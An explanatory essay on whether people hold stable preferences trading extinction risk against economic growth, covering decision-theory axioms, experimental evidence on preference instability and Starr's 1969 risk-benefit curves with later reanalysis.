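# Do People Have Stable Preferences Between Extinction Risk and Economic Growth?

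## What an indifference curve between extinction risk and growth is

An indifference curve is the set of combinations of two things that a person ranks as equally good. Economists usually draw one for two ordinary goods, such as food and leisure, to show how much of one a person would give up to get more of the other. In debates over nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence, the two things are the probability that humanity dies out and the speed at which people grow richer. Those who want to hurry or delay a dangerous technology often talk as if people had an exchange rate between the two, meaning the most extra extinction risk they would accept for a given gain in growth. If such a rate exists, it is the slope of an indifference curve. But some ways of caring about survival and prosperity don't produce a curve, and a curve that fits a person's answers now may not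 fit the answers they give later.

### Risk, growth and compounding

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define existential risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* as the probability that humanity dies out or that human welfare collapses just as completely and permanently. Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which everyone dies. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, described extinction in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) as the end of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. Most models and surveys use this narrower meaning.

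The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. It is easy to confuse with the cumulative probability over a whole period. At a constant hazard rate δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so a hazard of 0.1% a year gives a cumulative probability of about 5% over fifty years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. A question about "a 1% risk" therefore needs to specify whether the risk is per year or over the whole period.

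Growth means the yearly percentage rise in income or consumption per person. Small differences in it compound. Over fifty years, 2% growth multiplies income by 2.7 and 3% growth multiplies it by 4.4, which leaves people 63% richer than they would be at 2%. After a century, the factors are 7.2 and 19.

### The curve and its slope

With growth on the horizontal axis and the total probability of extinction, p, on the vertical axis, the curve slopes upward because a person who dislikes extinction risk needs more growth to make up for more of it. Combinations below and to the right of the curve are better than those on it, and combinations above and to the left are worse. A steep curve means that the person would accept a lot of extinction risk for a little growth.

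A formula for the curve needs an assumption about how the person handles uncertainty. The standard one is that she ranks options by expected utility: she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Give extinction the value zero. Let g be the growth rate if humanity survives, and V(g) the value she puts on survival with that growth. The expected value is then (1 − p)V(g), and the combinations on one curve are those for which

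(1 − p)V(g) = constant.

If g rises slightly, p has to rise by just enough to keep the product where it was. Calculus gives the slope:

dp/dg = (1 − p)V′(g) / V(g).

The left side is the exchange rate. On the right, V′(g) is the extra value of a little more growth, and V(g) is the value that extinction would destroy. The factor (1 − p) appears because people enjoy the growth only if they survive.

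Suppose a person values survival with 2% growth at 100 and survival with 3% growth at 104. Starting from no risk, she would accept an extinction risk of up to 3.8% for the extra percentage point of growth, since 0.962 × 104 is about 100. If the world already carried a 10% risk, she would accept another 3.5 percentage points of risk for the same gain. If no amount of growth could raise V above 110, the curve that starts at zero risk and 2% growth would never rise above a risk of 9.1%. Whether V has such a ceiling matters a great deal in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which calculates how much extinction risk faster growth from AI would justify.

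The zero in the formula needs some care. Utility scales have no natural zero, and Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero a free normalization. So it is, but only as long as V(g) measures the whole distance between survival and extinction. Suppose V(g) covers only the lives of people now alive, and the person also minds the loss of everyone who would have come later. Extinction then has a value of −D rather than zero, and the slope becomes

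dp/dg = (1 − p)V′(g) / (V(g) + D).

With D at 900 in the example above, the acceptable risk for the extra point of growth drops from 3.8% to 0.4%.

How large D should be is a moral question. The Australian Treasury lecture uses Derek Parfit's distinction between the total view, on which additional happy lives count as a gain, and person-affecting views, on which people who never come to exist suffer no harm. On a strict person-affecting view D is zero, but many people's intuitions imply a higher value. The planner in Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds either way. Jones notes that many people feel the two should not be treated the same. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the individual deaths it involves has a D above zero.

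But counting future generations does not always flatten the curve. Future people would benefit from growth too, so V′(g) can rise along with the denominator. In Jones's simplest model, the population size and the discount rate cancel out. In his fuller model, where the value of a year of life has a ceiling, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, unless the technology also lengthens lives. This is because ordinary growth would eventually approach the ceiling, so faster growth brings a limited gain while risking an endless future.

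### What must hold for a curve to exist

The first two requirements are completeness and transitivity, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is indifferent between them. A ranking is transitive if, whenever she ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, she also ranks C at least as high as A.

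Completeness is a demanding requirement. The same entry questions whether a person should be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. If preference is just what a person chooses, her preferences are automatically complete, since she has to pick something. But most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and she may pick without having made one. According to another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people neither have nor need complete preferences in many everyday cases. Few people have ever had to rank growth rates against chances of extinction.

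The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone would swap a slow, safe future for a middling one, swap the middling one for a fast, risky one, and then pay to return to the slow, safe one. A trader could take her through this cycle repeatedly and collect the fee each time. A group can be exploited in the same way even if every member's preferences are transitive, because majority voting among three people can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

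The third requirement, continuity, is the most important here. Suppose someone prefers survival with 3% growth to survival with 2%, and prefers either to extinction. Continuity requires some probability of extinction, above zero, at which a gamble between extinction and survival with 3% growth is as good to her as certain survival with 2% growth. That probability is her exchange rate between extinction risk and the extra percentage point of growth, starting from no risk. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility in general this way, by finding the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that a person considers as good as the middle one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

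The formula also requires independence, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* lists alongside transitivity and continuity. Independence means that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not reverse a person's preference between them. A person who violates independence may still have an indifference curve, but the formula will not describe it.

These conditions apply to one ranking at one moment, so meeting them doesn't make a preference stable. A stable preference is a ranking that stays the same across wordings, response methods, starting points and repeated questioning, as long as the options are the same. Someone could give an orderly set of answers on Monday and a different, equally orderly set on Tuesday. Laboratory attempts to draw people's indifference curves have found instability.

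Stable preferences do not require a constant exchange rate. The person who would accept 3.8 points of risk from a safe start and 3.5 from a dangerous one is using the same ranking in both cases. Preferences can also change, as when a woman becomes more cautious after the birth of a child. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, discusses how to model such changes and how to choose when one's preferences may shift. Someone whose answer flips when "1%" is reworded as "one in a hundred" may not have had a preference in the first place.

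### Absolute priority for survival

Some people hold that survival comes first and that growth may only break ties. Economists call these preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Someone with these preferences would choose 2% growth with a 1% extinction risk over 20% growth with a 1.000001% risk. Because she would take the faster growth if the risks were equal, no two different combinations are equally good to her. Each of her indifference curves is therefore a single point with no slope.

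Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a ranking like this. The function would have to give 3% growth a higher number than 2% growth at every level of risk, so each level of risk would take up an interval on the number line. These intervals could not overlap, because lower risk is always preferred, so each would contain a fraction that no other does. There are not enough fractions for this, because they can be put in a list, while the possible levels of risk form a continuum that no list can exhaust. The ranking violates continuity because a safer option with 2% growth is preferred to a riskier one with 3% however small the extra risk, but the order flips when the extra risk is exactly zero.

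Such a ranking is hard to live by. Almost any decision about a laboratory or a budget shifts the probability of extinction by some minute amount, so growth would hardly ever affect a choice. Someone who says that no growth is worth any risk may instead have a very flat curve, and we could only tell the difference by asking about tiny probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an intermediate position that James Griffin called discontinuity, in which, given enough of one value, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. For example, a person might trade risk for growth while the world is poor but refuse all such trades once everyone has enough, so her indifference curve would end at that point.

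### Options that a person cannot rank

A person may also find that two options are not equal even though neither is better. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two were equal, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, which seems wrong. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and applies it to careers as a corporate lawyer and as a philosopher, where adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary need not make the legal career better.

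The same argument applies to growth and extinction risk. Suppose A is 2% growth with a 1% risk of extinction, B is 3% growth with a 4% risk, and someone thinks it over and judges neither better. If she were indifferent, cutting the risk in A to 0.99% would make A better than B. If she still ranks neither above the other after the cut, she was not indifferent, and her graph has a band of unranked combinations with no indifference curve inside it.

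One objection is that either one option is better or the two are equal, and she just cannot tell which. Chang answers with a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A person can know everything relevant about how each tastes to her, judge neither better, and still not prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the coffee. This example is persuasive for drinks but less so for extinction, which nobody has experienced, and Chang accepts that a sceptic might agree about drinks but not about harder cases. Chang therefore offers a more abstract argument, which assumes only that for some very different items, a dollar more or less cannot turn the worse item into the better one. John Broome and others reply that "better" is vague, so these cases resemble borderline cases of "bald".

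Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about what it establishes. Chang thinks the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, and doubts that standard utility functions could model someone with such preferences. Boot defends Raz's view that the options are incomparable. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) objects that the argument counts against completeness only for someone who already has a reason to keep transitivity. The person choosing between A and B could be indifferent between B and each version of A while preferring the improved A to the original. Her ranking would then be complete but not transitive.

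This last dispute matters little for the curve, which needs both conditions. The objections from ignorance and vagueness matter more. If she is only ignorant, she has a curve but doesn't know where it lies, whereas if her preferences are vague, the curve has no exact location.

### Preferences, beliefs and available options

A person's choices don't reveal her indifference curve, even if it is perfectly sharp, because they also depend on her beliefs about probabilities and on which options exist. Suppose two people with identical preferences would both accept up to 3.8 points of extinction risk for one more point of growth, and a new technology would provide that growth. If one believes the technology adds 1 point of risk and the other believes it adds 10, the first will support it and the second will oppose it. Two people with very different curves can also vote the same way.

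Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the conflict between growth and survival is "typically illusory". In their basic model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and civilization passes through each level once. Faster progress therefore reduces the time spent at each dangerous level, and so the cumulative risk, provided that the world is on course to become safe. Richer societies are also willing to sacrifice more for safety. The argument covers a balanced acceleration of all technologies, and its conclusion becomes ambiguous where danger comes from the speed of development itself. It concerns the options available to people and implies nothing about their preferences. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, even a person who gives survival absolute priority should choose faster growth, and we could not infer the slope of her indifference curve from that choice.

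"More growth" is also ambiguous. If growth rises from 2% to 3% for fifty years and then falls back, people stay 63% richer than they would have been, which means they reach every later level of income about 25 years early. If the rise is permanent, the gap keeps widening: after a century people are 2.7 times as rich as they would have been, and after two centuries 7 times. If there is a maximum income humanity can ever reach, both changes only make humanity reach it sooner, and someone who cares solely about that final level would accept no risk for either. V(g) and its indifference curve therefore depend on whether the rise is temporary or permanent. Two people with the same preferences can give different answers about how much risk one more point of growth is worth because one pictured it lasting fifty years and the other pictured it lasting forever.

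## Laboratory attempts to draw people's indifference curves

In 1930 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked a research assistant at the University of Chicago to choose between imaginary collections of hats, shoes and overcoats. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, identifies this as the first attempt to draw a real person's indifference curves. The economist Henry Schultz had suggested the experiment. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he had wondered why Schultz read his papers on psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of its cause.

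Thurstone asked the assistant to compare one bundle, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, with more than 200 others in random order. He marked each bundle on a graph with a plus if she preferred it to the original and a minus if she did not, then drew a smooth curve between the pluses and the minuses, disregarding the few answers that fell on the wrong side. He assumed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of quantity, so each extra hat adds less than the one before. The best evidence for his curves was that he could predict fairly well how she would trade shoes for overcoats from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats.

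### Real pastries and real milkshakes

The assistant's choices were hypothetical, and in 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli". They also doubted that real goods would solve the problem. In their example, a child chooses between combinations of candy and ice cream and has to eat the one she picks. The experimenter would need to offer the same combinations over many days so that she could learn what they were like, with gaps so that she didn't choose something merely for a change. All this would yield a single observation, and the child's tastes would have changed before the experimenter had enough observations to draw a curve.

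Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart tried to save time in 1951 by asking many people a few questions each. They had 67 sociology students at Columbia University rank three combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon, repeated the exercise a month later, and merged the answers into one indifference map. The method works only if everyone has similar tastes, but Moscati points out that students who saw the same combinations ranked them differently. Anyone who pools survey answers to draw a society's indifference curve between extinction risk and growth faces the same problem.

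Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda published a better experiment in 1969. Seven undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew curves for money and pens, and for money and French pastries to be eaten on the spot. Each student first compared a reference bundle with a few others. If she preferred a bundle to the reference, she should also prefer any bundle with more of both goods, so these comparisons narrowed down where the curve could lie. She then drew the curve herself. At the end, the experimenters would pick a bundle at random. She would get that bundle if it lay above her curve, and the reference bundle if it lay below. A student who drew her curve in the wrong place therefore risked getting the bundle she liked less.

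The pen curves sloped downward and never crossed. The pastry curves turned upward once a student had had enough pastry, and those of three students merged at one end. That violates transitivity, because if two curves share a point, a better and a worse bundle must be equally good. MacCrimmon and Toda attributed the merging to the difficulty of drawing very small differences. Moscati suspects there would have been more violations if MacCrimmon and Toda had not explained to the students why curves shouldn't cross and let them correct their drawings.

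*Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* (Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger set of choices, made by 24 people at the University of Cambridge. In just under an hour, each participant made about 500 choices between pairs of combinations of two milkshakes, one high in fat and the other high in sugar. On average, one in five of the chosen combinations was pumped into the participant's mouth. The researchers counted two combinations as equally good when a participant picked each of them half the time. Unlike the pencil-drawn curves, this method allows for some inconsistency from one trial to the next.

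Each participant's three curves were in the right order and did not overlap. In a separate session, the participants bid money for the same combinations, and the bids nearly always rose from one curve to the next but stayed about the same along each curve. For all 24 participants, the curves implied by the bids matched those implied by the choices, within the margin of error. So when people judge something familiar that they can taste repeatedly, choices and bids made in separate sessions can reveal much the same tradeoff. The result does not cover people with very lopsided tastes, because Pastor-Bernier and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who valued one milkshake at more than three times the other.

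### When the starting point or the question changes

The milkshake drinkers owned neither option before choosing. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave students at the University of Victoria a good first and then offered to swap it. Of 76 students who received a coffee mug, 89% kept it when offered a large Swiss chocolate bar in exchange. Of 87 who started with the chocolate, only 10% gave it up for the mug. When 55 others chose between the two, 56% took the mug. Knetsch assigned the goods by class and had no reason to expect tastes to differ between classes, so the good students started with must have accounted for most of the difference.

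In another test, Knetsch gave 41 students two small chocolate bars and asked for the least money they would accept for them. He gave 39 others two dollars and asked for the fewest bars they would accept in exchange. The students who started with chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83 on average, and those who started with money valued it at about $0.90. This is an example of the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one has it. The effect is a problem for indifference curves, which are supposed to have the same slope in both directions. If it extends to extinction risk, people could be willing to give up much less growth to remove one point of risk than they would demand to accept one. The exchange rate found in a survey would then depend on which levels of risk and growth were presented as the current ones.

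The method of answering can even reverse a ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average, the two bets pay almost the same amount. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, with nothing at stake. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of these students put a higher price on the riskier one. Mere carelessness should make students choose the riskier bet and put a higher price on the safer one about as often, but 83% of them never did.

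The second experiment suggests a cause. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the riskier bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safer bet did. The size of the loss had no comparable effect on their bids. The size of the prize did affect their bids, but it had almost no effect on their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that a person setting a price starts from the amount she could win and doesn't adjust far enough for the odds, while a person choosing between two bets has no such starting point.

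The reversals persisted when people played for real money. In the third experiment, 14 men made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Six of them always priced the riskier bet higher after choosing the safer one, and another five sometimes did. A year later, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reported the same pattern among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the finding was irrelevant to economics, but they found the reversals again.

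Combinations of growth and extinction risk look more like these bets than like milkshakes, because one part is a probability and the other is not, which makes it hard to express one in terms of the other. A person may focus on growth when asked how much of it would justify a 1% risk, but on extinction when choosing between two complete futures. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic chose their pairs of bets to provoke reversals, and a person who strongly prefers one future to another might rank them the same way by either method.

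People's choices can be circular even when the method of asking stays the same. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. May attributed this to students picking whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. A cycle of this kind needs at least three criteria, so growth and extinction risk alone couldn't produce one, but actual policies also differ in who benefits and how soon.

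### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Someone could rank options consistently, and so pass a test of transitivity, without having a settled exchange rate between them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to an actual purchase. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

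Unfamiliarity was not the whole explanation. In the next experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a piercing 30-second tone. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept for tones of various lengths. The average was 40 cents in the group first asked about 10 cents and 60 cents in the group first asked about 50 cents. Ariely and colleagues report that the effect persisted as participants gained more experience of the noise.

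They infer that a person often has only a range of acceptable prices, and that an irrelevant number can determine where in that range her first answer falls. Her later answers look orderly because she remembers the first and keeps the rest consistent with it. The same could happen with extinction risk. Two people might both accept more risk for 3% growth than for 2.5%, and each draw a neat curve, but one curve could be ten times as high as the other because an interviewer had mentioned a 1% risk to one person and a 0.1% risk to the other.

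Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but smaller than in the keyboard experiment. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, noted that studies of anchors and willingness to pay had given inconsistent results. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect, weaker than the early reports. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a broader meta-analysis, found a large overall effect, but a reduced or absent one when the anchor was a random number or when participants had incentives. Incentives made no discernible difference in the studies that Maniadis combined, but both reviews found that random anchors have weaker effects, so the social security result is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The weaker effect of random anchors is less reassuring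 about extinction, because the numbers people see there are rarely random and come from experts, advocates or the answer options in a survey.

### Small risks of death

People's valuations can also stay nearly the same when the amount at stake changes many times over, a pattern called scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for covers to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

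People need not value the last bird as much as the first, so the third group's offer need not have been a hundred times the first group's. But diminishing value alone can't easily explain an increase of only 10% when the number of deaths rose a hundredfold. Defenders of such surveys pointed out that respondents were also told what share of the whole bird population had died (much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2%). Anyone who went by the percentages may have seen three small losses. Daniel Kahneman proposed that people price a mental image, such as one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that the image is the same whatever the number of birds.

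For small risks to one's own life, the theory makes a sharper prediction. Let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w, and give death the value zero, as in the extinction formula. If a person faces a risk of death p and can reduce it by a small amount Δ, the most she should pay is roughly

m = Δ · u(w) / ((1 − p)u′(w)),

where u′(w) is the value of a little more wealth. Everything after Δ is almost constant as long as the payment is a small part of her wealth, so removing ten times the risk should be worth nearly ten times the money. Suppose she would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Dividing the payment by the risk gives $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. For a reduction of 10 in 100,000 she should therefore pay close to $1,000. If she offers $120, the value of a statistical life drops to $1.2 million, and an analyst can get either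 figure by choosing which question to ask.

James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys of this kind in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999). In most of these surveys, the amount people offered to pay rose much less than in proportion to the risk reduction, and in some, people offered no more for a large reduction than for a small one.

The growth a person demands for a small extinction risk should also be roughly proportional to that risk. The person in the earlier example would accept up to 3.8 points of risk for one more point of growth. If growth adds value steadily over that range, she should accept about 0.4 points of risk for a tenth of a point of growth. If she instead names 3 points in both cases, her answers imply exchange rates ten times apart, a difference that reflects the two questions more than her preferences.

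### Practice, incentives and clearer risks

Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later offered a general defence of stable preferences. According to his discovered-preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but must discover what they are. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, but with practice, feedback and incentives, their choices come closer to what they want. If he is right, an experiment on beginners measures their confusion along with their preferences.

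The economist John List tested this idea at trading-card shows. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If the starting item made no difference, about half should have traded. Close to half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did. When List repeated the test with mugs and chocolate, the dealers again showed little attachment to what they had received. Years of trading may have taught them to ignore who owned what at the start, or people with little attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared after careful training and practice, which choice of profession cannot easily explain.

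But practice doesn't always help. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave mugs and other goods to half their participants and let them trade in a market. The endowment effect persisted despite chances to learn. This may be because a few rounds in a classroom are much less practice than a dealer gets. That explanation is less convincing for the annoying tone, because the first number still influenced people after they had heard the tone repeatedly.

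Visual aids can help people understand small probabilities. Corso, Hammitt and Graham reported in 2001 that respondents who saw risks as an array of dots gave roughly proportional answers, whereas those without any visual aid did not. So part of the insensitivity comes from not grasping how much larger one small probability is than another. A person who doesn't grasp the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000 could still have a firm view about how much her life is worth.

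This last remedy carries over most easily to extinction. A respondent can look at 10,000 dots with one coloured in, then at 10,000 with a hundred coloured in, and understand the difference between a 0.01% and a 1% risk without having lived through either. She can also reconsider answers that conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 men who had reversed themselves in the roulette experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after the experimenter described a money pump based on their own prices. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. The same kind of interview could show someone that her answers about growth and risk conflict. But the nine who changed their answers may have been making up their preferences rather than discovering them. Ariely and colleagues give a reason to suspect this, since consistency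 with an earlier answer shows little if the earlier answer was arbitrary.

An experimenter can hand over a pastry or spin a roulette wheel, but cannot give a participant the future she has chosen. Her choice therefore carries no real incentive, and the objection that Wallis and Friedman made to the imaginary hats applies in full. Repeating the choice would not help even if it were possible. Someone who accepts a 4% risk of extinction for faster growth will survive and grow richer 96 times out of 100, which would suggest to her that she had been too cautious. In the other four cases she would die and could not learn from the outcome.

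People do get practice with smaller versions of this choice. They take riskier jobs for higher pay, and they know what it is like to live with more or less money. If Plott is right, this practice could give them a fairly stable rate at which they trade income against their own risk of death. Someone who thinks extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves could apply that rate to extinction risk, after adjusting for growth benefiting everyone. Someone who also minds the loss of future generations must also value that loss, which she has never practiced doing through a job or purchase.

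## Starr's 1969 estimate of the risk society accepts for a benefit

Accident records and wages might show the rate at which people trade income against danger. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for such a rate in his 1969 *Science* article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He wanted to help governments decide how much danger to allow from large technologies such as nuclear power. He took the deaths that existing technologies caused as evidence of the risk society had already accepted, rather than asking people how much they would accept. His estimate is therefore based on revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices people have actually made.

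### Starr's curves

Starr compared miners' accident rates with their hourly wages and found that accidents rose with roughly the cube of the wage. He then turned to activities across society. For each one, he estimated the yearly benefit in dollars to each person involved and plotted it against the risk of death. He drew one curve for voluntary risks, which a person chooses to run, as a skier does. He drew another for involuntary risks, which come with living in a society, such as the dangers of generating electricity. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his main conclusions:

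- The risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit goes with eight times the risk.
- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The risk of death from disease seems to be a psychological yardstick for how much other risk people will accept.

In symbols, the first conclusion is R = kB³, where R is the accepted risk, B is the benefit, and k is about 1,000 times as large for voluntary risks as for involuntary ones. The slope of the curve is 3R/B, so a 1% larger benefit makes up for about 3% more risk.

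Starr himself called the cubic relation crude and referred to his findings as "interesting points". Otway and Cohen re-examined the findings because other writers had begun to treat them almost as laws of human behaviour.

### From existing risk to accepted risk

Starr explicitly assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict future choices. His reading also requires that people knew the existing risks, chose them, and would have refused much greater ones.

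Accident records contain actual death rates, but people act on how dangerous they believe an activity is. If passengers think flying is a hundred times as dangerous as it is and still fly, they accept far more risk than the records show. It is also doubtful that people chose these risks. A miner may have no other job available, and a household that uses electricity has little say in how many people die producing it.

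The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose the people of a region would tolerate up to 50 deaths a year rather than go without electricity, but engineers can cheaply reduce the number to 5. The records will show 5 deaths a year. On a graph of risk against benefit, the indifference curve passes through 50, where having electricity is just as good as not having it, so the actual power supply lies well below the curve. Starr's results therefore depend partly on the cost of safety, and a cheaper safety device would change them even if nobody's preferences changed. Anyone who infers a society's preferences from its spending during Covid-19 faces a similar problem.

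Starr's cubic curve would also be odd as an indifference curve. Under the expected-utility formula, the risk of death a person accepts rises at most in proportion to the money she gets for it, but on Starr's curve it rises with the cube of the benefit. Even if the points had fitted the curve perfectly, they would be hard to read as the risks one person would accept for different benefits. They may instead reflect differences between the activities and between the people who take part in them.

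### Refitting the data

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's figures. They objected that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work rather than danger, so they subtracted $2 an hour, roughly what coal mines paid for basic services in 1967, and compared accident rates with the remainder. This made the relationship nearly linear.

Two hypothetical mines show how this can happen. One pays $2.50 an hour, and the other pays $4.00 and has four times the accident rate. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6 cubed is about 4, which fits Starr's cubic relationship. Subtracting $2 from each wage leaves 50 cents and $2 as pay for danger, so four times the accident rate goes with four times the danger pay.

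The expected-utility formula predicts a straight line for small risks, but the mining data are weak evidence for it. Guides to setting wages put hazard pay at no more than 10% of the total, or 40 cents of a $4 wage, so much of the remainder must pay for something else. Larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones even though the smaller ones had more accidents. When Connolly and Mazur added other mining industries and states, they concluded that the data did not justify inferring any relation.

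For voluntary activities across society, Otway and Cohen found that the best fit had risk rising as the 1.8 power of benefit. For involuntary ones, they had only three usable points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Starr had included natural hazards as a fourth, but he had placed them arbitrarily along the benefit axis because they have no benefit. With the other three points, the best fit was roughly a sixth power.

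| Data | Starr's power | Otway and Cohen's power | Increase in risk when the benefit doubles, after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining wages | 3 | about 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | 3 | about 6 | 64 times |

Starr could give a single figure of 1,000 for voluntary risks because both of his curves were cubic, and two cubic curves stay the same factor apart at every level of benefit. With powers of 1.8 and 6, the ratio between them shrinks about eighteenfold each time the benefit doubles, and the curves eventually cross. Otway and Cohen still thought that people care about controlling a risk and being able to avoid it, but they considered any number for the difference speculative.

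The benefits were uncertain too. Starr estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of national output per head, based on how much output would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got only about $100. Because risk rises with the cube of benefit on Starr's curves, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in risk, which is also the distance between his voluntary and involuntary curves. The lower estimate would therefore move electric power from the involuntary curve to the voluntary one without any change in how dangerous or voluntary it is.

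Starr's evidence for the disease yardstick included the history of driving. As cars became safer, more people used them, until nearly everyone did and the risk levelled off near that of disease. But while participation rose about sevenfold, disposable income rose about fourfold after inflation, so more people may have driven because they could afford cars.

Otway and Cohen concluded that a simple mathematical relation between risk and benefit was unlikely. The exponents they fitted are no better a guide to what society wants than Starr's because, as they acknowledge, a curve through three points can change drastically when one point moves. People may still have an exchange rate between risk and benefit, but Starr's data are too sparse to reveal it. The data also cover only activities that kill some people while society survives, so they don't show how much people would give up to protect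 future generations.

### Asking people which risks are acceptable

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs tried a different method in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978). Slovic and Lichtenstein had already studied preference reversals between bets. The five researchers questioned 76 people in Oregon, all members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) or their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, food colouring, handguns, surgery and nuclear power.

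Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated. One group rated the benefits to society and ignored the risks, while the other rated the risk of dying and ignored the benefits. Each participant gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as much. Both groups then judged whether each existing risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. If they judged it too high or too low, they gave the factor by which it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk. For example, a technology with a perceived risk of 50 that should be five times safer has an acceptable risk of 10.

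Participants judged the current risk too high half of the time, acceptable 40% of the time, and lower than necessary 10%. This undermines Starr's premise, because people were living with many risks they did not consider acceptable. Perceived risk had little systematic relation to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk did rise with benefit. The correlation was 0.42 in the group that had rated risks and 0.31 in the group that had rated benefits, so differences in benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

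Even these answers reflected people's beliefs about the cost of safety as well as their preferences. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one that is "good enough", meaning that more safety would not be worth its cost. Two people with the same preferences could therefore disagree about whether the current risk from cars was too high, if one thought a safer car would be cheap and the other thought it would be expensive.

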